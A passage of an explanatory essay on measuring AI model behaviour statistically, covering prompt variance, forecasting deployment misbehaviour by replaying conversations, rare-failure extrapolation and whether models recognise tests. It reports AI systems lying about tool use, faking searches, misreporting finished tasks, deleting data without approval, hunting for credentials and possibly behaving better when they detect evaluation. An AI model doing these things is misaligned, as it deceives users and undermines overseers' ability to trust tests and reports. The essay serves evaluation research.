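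None of these percentages can go straight into the formula for G, because in the formula differences between models are what the tester wants to measure, while in these studies they contribute to the error. The shares for the two benchmarks also depend on the design, so prompts might matter more in an MMLU test that used one wording instead of averaging over four.

The small share for prompts on MMLU also depends on which prompts count as equivalent. Messing excluded a fifth wording that didn't ask for a letter, because many responses were cut off before the model answered. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share from 3% to 70%. Excluding that wording is reasonable for a test of knowledge, but the cut-off responses would be a serious problem for a company whose software used it.

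The estimates are still useful for planning. On AILuminate, Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. On MMLU, adding questions helped most until no more were available, and then adding wordings helped most.

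The estimate closest to V_mc comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Messing reanalyzed results for 17 models under six harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Some models did better with particular harnesses, and this interaction had a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. A gap between two models measured under one harness would therefore typically be off by about five points, or about two if the tester averaged over six harnesses. The leaderboard's own error bars separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, but none were separated once Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and harness.

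All these studies measure capability or how models grade, except AILuminate, where the judges caused most of the uncertainty. None of them provides a typical V_mc for propensities such as flattery or deception, so a tester would have to estimate it for the behavior being tested.

### Repeated answers to the same question

The leaderboard's error bars were too narrow because they reflected only reruns of the same tasks. A tester can make a related mistake by treating repeated answers to the same question as independent. Suppose a model answers 100 questions 20 times each and is right half the time. Treating the 2,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But if the model always gives the same answer to the same question, the repeats add no information, and the standard error is 5 points. The simplest remedy is to average the 20 answers to each question and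 calculate the standard error from the 100 averages.

Questions can also come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends a clustered standard error for these cases:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, s_i is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, and is positive when a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together.

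On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which contains translations of the same math problems, the ratio was 1.88. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, attributes the threefold difference on DROP to repeated answers, but the difference comes from questions being grouped by passage.

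A whole test can also form one group. If every result comes from one judge using one prompt, all the results share whatever is unusual about that combination, and collecting more results the same way won't remove it. Messing simulated this with comparisons of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena. With 2,000 comparisons scored by one judge under one prompt, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. It contained that average more often with 100 comparisons, because the interval was wider. The same problem arises when a tester runs thousands of requests under a single system prompt and wants to know how a model behaves under others.

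### Estimating scores over many templates

Covering many wordings is expensive. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so trying 100 prompt templates on all of them would take 1.4 million runs. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a cheaper method called PromptEval. The results form a grid, with a row for each template and a column for each question. PromptEval fills in most of the grid by prediction:

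1. Select a small share of the cells, so that each template and each question appears about equally often.
2. Run the model on those cells and record whether each answer is correct.
3. Fit the formula P(correct) = σ(θ_i − β_j), where θ_i measures how well template i works, β_j measures how hard question j is, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the bilogistic model.
4. Use the formula to predict the remaining cells.
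5. Average the real and predicted results in each row to estimate the template's score, then sort the scores to get their distribution.

With 100 templates and 200 runs, each template gets only two questions, too few for a simple average to be useful. PromptEval does better because it uses results from all the templates to estimate how hard each question is. It can also estimate how well a template works from features of its text, such as punctuation.

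The distribution of scores across prompts contains more information than the average. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 5th percentile for people with no experience writing prompts and the 95th for experts. On MMLU, they could estimate these percentiles across 100 templates with about as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. Estimating the median usually took only 200 runs per subject, but the extreme percentiles took more.

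They also ran 15 open models with all 100 templates. Each model's overall MMLU score changed relatively little across templates, but within a single subject the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points.

The formula assumes that a good template helps on every question, which Sadrieh's experiments contradict. Errors in individual cells may cancel out when PromptEval averages a row, so its estimates for whole templates can still be accurate.

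PromptEval also gives every template the same weight, and Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the templates. The 5th percentile of performance across 100 computer-generated templates may be quite different from what the 5% of users with the worst results experience. To account for this, Zhao proposes a second set of weights, K(x | d), which describes how often a given group of users expresses request d with wording x. Estimating these weights would require collecting evidence of how those users write.

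### Whether anyone can specify D

For an existing product, records of real conversations can serve as a sample of D. It's much less clear what D should be for a new product, or for a general chatbot that people can ask about anything.

A skeptic could argue that a tester can't justify assuming any particular distribution of contexts for open-ended conversation. Nobody has a complete list of contexts to sample from, and people's requests change with the news and with what they learn the model can do. The tester can calculate R(D) for any chosen D, but the model may face a different distribution. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) places the burden of proof on whoever relies on the evidence, so an institution that uses AI to make important decisions about people would have to show that its evidence extends to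 the people, circumstances and time periods in question.

D can also depend on the model. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users adjust their prompts to the model they have, so two models can end up with different distributions. In an invented example, a new model succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones, compared with 90% and 50% for the old model. The new model has a higher success rate on any fixed mix of these requests. But if users respond by raising the share of hard requests from 10% to 50%, the observed success rate falls from 86% to 77.5%. Both comparisons are correct, but the first measures which model is better at the same work and the second measures how often users will see a failure.

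Other researchers avoid having to specify every possible use by limiting their claims. Developers of automated vehicles state an operational design domain, which lists the conditions a system is designed for, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues explain in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) that the developer then has to justify only that the system is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) recommends the same approach for general AI models and calls it unproductive to assume that evaluators must first deal with every conceivable task.

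In Zhao's example, a company might accept a version of its customer-support system only if it can be 95% confident that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes. If the company sampled disputes independently from its own customers' requests, 119 in a row without a serious failure would be enough. The result would not apply to other companies' customers, and a change to the system prompt could require a new test.

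Automated driving also shows how easily people overlook the domain. California collected reports of how often test vehicles' automated systems disengaged, and people used them to compare companies. But companies chose different routes and conditions, so a low rate could mean a better system or easier roads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "evaluation contract" that states the domain, the outcome and the amount of exposure before anyone interprets the data. Many published AI scores lack information more basic than this. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them, such as prompt or sampling settings.

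Stating a domain isn't enough, because a list of permitted conditions doesn't include how often each one occurs. Companies A and B could both describe their domain as "routine questions, coding and agent work", even though model X's rate would be ten times as high at company B. Zhao notes that assessing an automated vehicle also requires probabilities for the scenarios within its domain. A chatbot's domain may also be harder to enforce than a vehicle's, since a customer with a billing dispute can easily start asking for medical advice.

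When nobody can defend exact weights, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible ones. Suppose company A knows only that coding makes up at most 15% of its use and agent work at most 2%. Model X's rate would then be at most 0.78%, so X is safer than Y whatever the exact mix. If agent work might reach 5%, X's rate could be as high as 1.38%, and the test results don't show which model is safer. Mukundan and colleagues similarly propose that when evidence supports only a range of values, regulators should ask whether an action would be justified throughout that range.

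For a general chatbot, the plausible range may be too wide to give a useful estimate of prevalence. But if one model misbehaves less than another in every context, it also misbehaves less on average under any fixed D. A tester who found this pattern in every context that matters could therefore rank the two models without knowing any weights.

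## Predicting deployment behavior from earlier conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) tests whether OpenAI could use people's past conversations with one model to forecast how often its successor would misbehave.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
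2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Freeze the grader's instructions for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

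The forecast is therefore a prevalence, R(D), that combines the new model's conditional rates with the old model's contexts. It will be wrong if people use the new model differently, or if the model behaves differently in the simulation than in the product. The simulation also stops after one reply, so no user reacts to what the new model wrote. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

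Step 5 compares two results from the same grader. If the grader wrongly flags as many replies before release as after, the forecast can look accurate even though both rates are too high. This may matter for fabricated facts, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report published with the model) describes the grader for that category as less precise.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations held from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast the behavior of each of the last three models from conversations with its predecessor. They tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven covered disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others covered dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 did the grading, and for the second group it could also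 read the tested model's reasoning.

### Which way the rates moved

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that OpenAI selected because earlier models had responded to them badly. The second assumed that each rate would be the same as under the previous model.

Deployment simulation was good at predicting whether a behavior would become more or less common. In the nine disallowed-content categories that Challenging Prompts covered, rates changed by at least 1.5-fold between releases in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%). Three of the misses for Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Excluding extremism narrows the gap considerably,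 to nine out of ten for the simulation and seven out of ten for Challenging Prompts. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the changes of at least 1.5-fold.

These predictions compare simulated rates for the old and new models, so an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. For example, the simulated rate of hateful replies rose from 14.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. The real rate rose from 17.8 to 39.0, so the forecast was right about the direction but well short of the new rate.

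The rates themselves were harder to predict. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is like predicting 15 or 6.7 cases when the real number is 10. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That high correlation is easy to achieve because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others under every model. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlate with the real rates at about 0.88, while GPT-5.2's old rates correlate with them at about 0.87. Using the old rates as the forecast, with no simulation, would have worked nearly as well on this measure.

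### No better than assuming no change

The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
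| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the assumption of unchanged rates. They scored each forecast p with the negative log-likelihood:

−(K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)) ÷ N

N is the number of real replies, and K is the number of those the grader flagged. A lower score is better, and a prediction that is off by a given factor raises the score more for a common behavior than for a rare one. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, so if neither method were better, a result at least this favorable to the simulation would occur about two-thirds of the time.

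The simulation's large gain on lying about tools almost exactly canceled its loss on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

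They also point out that the simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in eight of the 11 behavior categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only three of the other nine. I would discount this comparison because it sorts the categories by the outcome. The old rate will naturally be a poor prediction where the rate changed a lot and a good one where it didn't, and nobody knows before a release which behaviors will change a lot.

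The simulation did better against Challenging Prompts, with closer estimates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But this is not a clean confirmation. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before they looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods, and correcting these made the simulation look worse in both comparisons. The p-value against Challenging Prompts was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the revised ones, and 0.047 after the corrections.

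Calculator hacking was also the method's main success at finding a new behavior. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers ran the automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies only after release, but it would have found the behavior beforehand. So the method could detect a new behavior and still badly misestimate how often it occurred two models later. Finding one fairly common behavior also gives little evidence about what else an audit would catch.

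### Changed conversations or an unfaithful simulation

To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on the openings of its own real conversations. This gave them three rates for each behavior:

- **A:** GPT-5.4's simulated replies to conversations from GPT-5.2 (the forecast)
- **B:** GPT-5.4's simulated replies to conversations from GPT-5.4
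- **C:** GPT-5.4's real replies

A and B come from the same model in the same test environment, so a difference between them must come from the conversations (or from chance). B and C come from the same model and the same kind of conversations, so a difference between them points to the environment. The two ratios multiply to give the total error:

A ÷ C = (A ÷ B) × (B ÷ C)

Suppose the forecast is 10 cases, the second simulation gives 20, and the real number is 60. The change in conversations then accounts for a factor of two and the environment for a factor of three, so the forecast is too low by a factor of six. The two effects can also partly cancel each other.

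Differences between the simulated environment and the real one caused most of the largest errors. With a perfectly faithful environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment accounts for at least an eightfold error in the forecast for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they have since fixed. Behaviors that involve tools are also hard to reproduce because a web search, for example, may return different results weeks later.

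The small effect of changed conversations is encouraging for generalization, since it suggests that people used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2. But this is a fairly easy case, because the two models were consecutive versions of the same product, released only months apart. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

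For the typical behavior, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. The researchers sampled conversations from each model's whole period of use, but now think that using only the most recent weeks might have worked better.

### Conversations that don't look like tests

Replaying real conversations also removes many of the signs a model could use to recognize a test. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, and another looked for "metagaming", reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

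| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

Simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones on all three measures. The detector classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

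The traditional tests included coding benchmarks, mathematics competitions and tests for scheming. The detector seemed to recognize them mostly by obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A capability test that looks like an exam may still give accurate results, since a model will probably solve an equation the same way whether or not it is being tested. Looking like a test matters more when measuring propensity, because a model might behave well only when it is being checked. These measurements don't show how much awareness of being tested changes behavior.

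### Simulating an agent's tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. A tester could give the new model access to live systems, but then it might delete real data during the test. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model play the part of the tools. To make its answers realistic, they gave it:

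- the original conversation, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a searchable database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used the company's coding agent, Codex. A judging model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had none of the extra resources, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. When it had all of them, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the judge against each other, so a different judge might notice things this one missed.

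Comparing simulated rates of misbehavior with real ones is a more direct check than testing whether the simulations fool a judge. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own coding sessions with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were close to the real ones, with differences that OpenAI describes as "just about, within error bars". The GPT-5.6 system card reports that simulations predicted more severe misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5. OpenAI then found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use. This is good evidence that the method can predict a change in agents' behavior, but it covers only one pair of models inside one company. Some of the replayed sessions also came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

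OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes using this method to compare two models by replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's replies received 34 flags for severe misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but Astra was flagged more often for one behavior, searching for credentials. Each model ran with its own system prompt, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the weights.

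Evaluation awareness was also higher in these simulations than in the ChatGPT study. It appeared in Astra's reasoning on 9.6% of the replayed tasks and in GPT-5.6 Sol's on 2.8%, compared with a rate of 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so some of the difference may reflect the models rather than the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra ranked better only because it detected the test, although a model can detect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

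### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only a developer has records of its own users' conversations, but outside researchers could use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) accepted that a model's behavior is "always conditional on the context" and saw little reason to expect conversations this old to predict current rates of misalignment.

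Earlier conversations were moderately useful for predicting deployment behavior. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three models, and the resulting estimates of misbehavior rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50%. So behavior carried over from contexts in one period to those in another, but the loss of accuracy shows that the choice of contexts still mattered.

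Some individual forecasts were much worse than the average. When Sheahan and Carroll included two more models, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking appeared in the conversations at a rate similar to the real one, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written all the earlier replies.

WildChat did worst on the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as misreporting completed tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. A few extreme misses probably dominate that figure, because the two also report an average error of only a factor of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, most of which are in this group. Poor results are unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting.

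Outside researchers also can't usually read a model's private reasoning. When the grader couldn't see that reasoning, the average error on misalignment categories in the main study rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a larger loss of accuracy for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model privately thought.

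Anyone can use WildChat, so it also allows comparisons between different companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply was misaligned in any way. They compared the resulting ranking of models with published results from Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which an AI auditor invents scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehavior. For the 11 models with both scores, the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

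The rankings stayed similar despite a large change of context. One possible explanation is that everyday failures and serious misbehavior have a common cause. Another is that Petri's overall score depends heavily on everyday failures, such as making things up, so the two methods measure much the same thing. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. A second judging model gave almost the same order, but OpenAI made both judges, so this check can't rule out a bias toward OpenAI's models.

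### Other tests based on real use

OpenAI had used real conversations in other ways before this study. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes having a reasoning model search users' responses for signs of unknown kinds of model misbehavior. A user's complaint can reveal an error that no grader was looking for, but only after release. Deployment simulation runs before release, so it can't draw on such complaints.

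OpenAI now makes these forecasts as part of its release process, but checking them has been harder. In the GPT-5.5 system card, it estimated rates of disallowed content on a sample resembling real traffic, as it had for GPT-5.4. By the time GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened in deployment. An improved method may well make better forecasts, but no one can measure its accuracy unless it stays unchanged long enough to test.

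Anthropic has also replayed real coding sessions from Claude Code. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model acted less destructively than Claude Opus 4.6 when continuing these transcripts. In a separate test of destructive actions, Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25% for Opus 4.5.

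Another approach is to start with an invented test and add real material. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A judge then mistook its transcripts for real ones 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%, but the tested models' cheating rate didn't change significantly. An unrealistic test may therefore still give roughly the right rate for some behaviors. Adding realistic wording alone seems to help less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that a tool for writing lifelike user messages improved the opening message but not the transcript as a whole.

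### Conversations outside the sample

The ChatGPT study covered only people who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. It left out employees, ChatGPT Enterprise (the company's business product), Codex, and Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't keep in a user's history. It also left out conversations with attached files and all use through the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. The forecasts therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's use, and people who declined to share their conversations may well ask about different things.

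Leaving out the API matters most because companies that use it write their own system prompts, and the replayed conversations contained none of these. A changed instruction can greatly alter how often a model refuses or cheats. OpenAI noticed a similar effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, whose tendency to overstep its instructions could be stronger under system prompts that emphasized persistence. A company with such a prompt can't assume that the ChatGPT forecast applies to its product. If it has kept its own conversations, it could replay them with the new model before switching. It could also test a new system prompt by inserting it into the old conversations, although the users' messages would still be responses to a model running under the old prompt.

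New uses are harder to predict because there are no earlier conversations to replay. When a developer first connects a chatbot to people's bank accounts, for example, its records contain no requests to move money. The developer could invent such requests, but would again have to guess what people will ask. It could also collect requests from a small trial, but the participants may use the feature differently from everyone else.

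## Contexts that tests miss

A representative sample of real conversations can still contain no examples of a rare failure. A larger sample is more likely to include one, but adding tests doesn't help if every test has a feature that real use lacks, such as looking like a test.

### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each conversation, and a tester draws n conversations independently from real use. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

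(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Kaur credits this rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The rule explains why the company in Zhao's example needed 119 billing disputes, since 3/119 is about 2.5%.

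Even a huge sample can miss a failure that matters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur about 100 times in a product that handled a billion. The chance that it appears in a random sample of 1 million is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%. A sample with no failures would only show that the rate is probably below 3 in a million, a bound 30 times the true rate.

How informative a clean result is depends on the failure rate in question. Kaur asks how strongly the result of a 520-prompt benchmark favors one harm rate over another half as high.

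| Rates compared | No harmful responses | One harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Favors 0.5% by 14 to 1 | Favors 0.5% by 7 to 1 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Favors 0.05% by 1.3 to 1 | Favors 0.1% by 1.5 to 1 |

In the first row, even one harmful response favors the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five. In the second row, neither result is much evidence for either rate. A benchmark of this size can therefore provide good evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones.

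### Forecasting the worst prompts

A test usually records whether each response was a failure, which hides near misses. A prompt that produces harmful output once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly pass, and so will one that never does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden difference to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts. Their method has four steps:

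1. Estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the behavior. (This is r(c), which they call the elicitation probability.)
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = a × ψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

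The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution.

Suppose, for example, that the top one in 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top one in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 for the top one in 10,000 and 1.78 for the top one in 100,000. The top one in 100,000 prompts would then fail about 1.7% of the time, even though no prompt in a test of 1,000 came close to that rate.

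The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. Most of these tests measured the often tiny probability of one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller test, they sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a key term, and the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

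They also applied the method to system prompts. They wrote 100,000 for different jobs and personalities, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast for the worst system prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where the misaligned answer never had a probability above 50% during testing.

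All these forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. They also assume that the ten worst prompts indicate what the next ones will look like. A failure with an unrelated cause, such as a rare file format missing from the sample, would not affect the line. The largest simulated deployment was 1,000 times the size of the test, so extending the line to billions of conversations would be a further extrapolation.

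Looking only at the worst prompt can also understate the danger. If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, no single prompt looks risky, but the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

### Looking where failures are likely

Testers who know where failures cluster can do better than sampling at random. Suppose the failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations happens only when people ask about medicine doses for newborns. One in 10,000 conversations is on this subject, and the model fails in one in 1,000 of those. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 100 on the subject and probably no failures. A tester using stratified sampling would instead collect, say, 10,000 conversations on the subject, expect about ten failures, and weight the failure rate by the subject's share of use, as in the example of company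 A.

Reweighting does the correction after the data already exist. If the contexts in a test come from a distribution Q instead of D, the tester can weight each result by how much more common its context is in real use:

R(D) = Σ Q(c) × (D(c) ÷ Q(c)) × r(c), summed over all contexts

Reweighting an old dataset takes less work than collecting new conversations, but it adds no observations. If the dataset contains two conversations about newborns, a larger weight makes those two count for more, so one chance failure could dominate the estimate. If it contains none, Q(c) is zero and no weight can make up for the missing data.

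In an adversarial search, a person or program keeps changing the prompt until the model fails. This can uncover failures that random sampling would almost never reach, but the share of attempts that succeed depends on the searcher as much as on the model. Reweighting usually can't convert that share into an estimate of how often the model would fail in use, because nobody knows how likely the search was to try each prompt or how often users would write it. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to come up in practice, and can miss others by looking among the wrong kinds of prompt. A successful search therefore supports the claim that a failure exists, as does a harmful request that gets past a model in only one of several wordings.

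An unsuccessful search can be good evidence of safety, but only if the search would probably have succeeded against an unsafe model and failed against a safe one. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a search succeeds 90% of the time against a high-risk model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, so one unsuccessful search favors the acceptable model by 9 to 1. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to favor a 0.05% harm rate over a 0.1% rate as strongly. If the search succeeded 90% of the time against both kinds of model, a failure wouldn't help the tester tell them apart. To estimate these success rates, testers would have to try the search on models whose safety they already knew.

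### Whether models recognize tests

If a model behaves differently whenever it recognizes a test, sampling more prompts or searching harder won't reveal how it behaves in real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built the first large benchmark of models' ability to recognize tests, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They asked nine leading models whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AUROC, a measure of how well the models separated the two kinds of transcript, was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work, where guessing would give 0.5.

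Li and colleagues updated the benchmark with newer tests and more varied real conversations. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. Leading models released since then may well do better still.

The scores depend partly on details unrelated to testing. All the models judged real transcripts written by Claude models to be more lifelike than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and which model wrote a transcript explained 11% of the variation in their judgments. The difference persisted when Li and colleagues had another model rewrite up to nine of the final messages. Outside researchers who replay another company's conversations could therefore unintentionally make them look more or less natural. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same model family as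 the model being tested.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested otherwise. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's measurements of two Claude models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.5 mentioned a test unprompted 11.0% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. Opus 4.6 may have thought about testing less often, or it may have recognized tests without saying so.

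In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the internal activity of six open models. At the best layer, the probes distinguished test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But a prompt's probe score was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned being tested. The probes may have detected recognition that the models didn't express, or just a difference in style between benchmark questions and ordinary chat.

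Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. That caution makes sense only if recognizing the test might have changed the model's behavior.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

Let s be the share of contexts that a model recognizes as tests, r₁ its rate of misbehavior in those contexts, and r₀ its rate in the others. The overall rate is then

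s × r₁ + (1 − s) × r₀

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognizes 80% of test prompts, the measured rate will be 1.8%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in deployment will be 4.8%. But if the model misbehaves equally often whether or not it recognizes a test, the test is accurate however often the model recognizes it.

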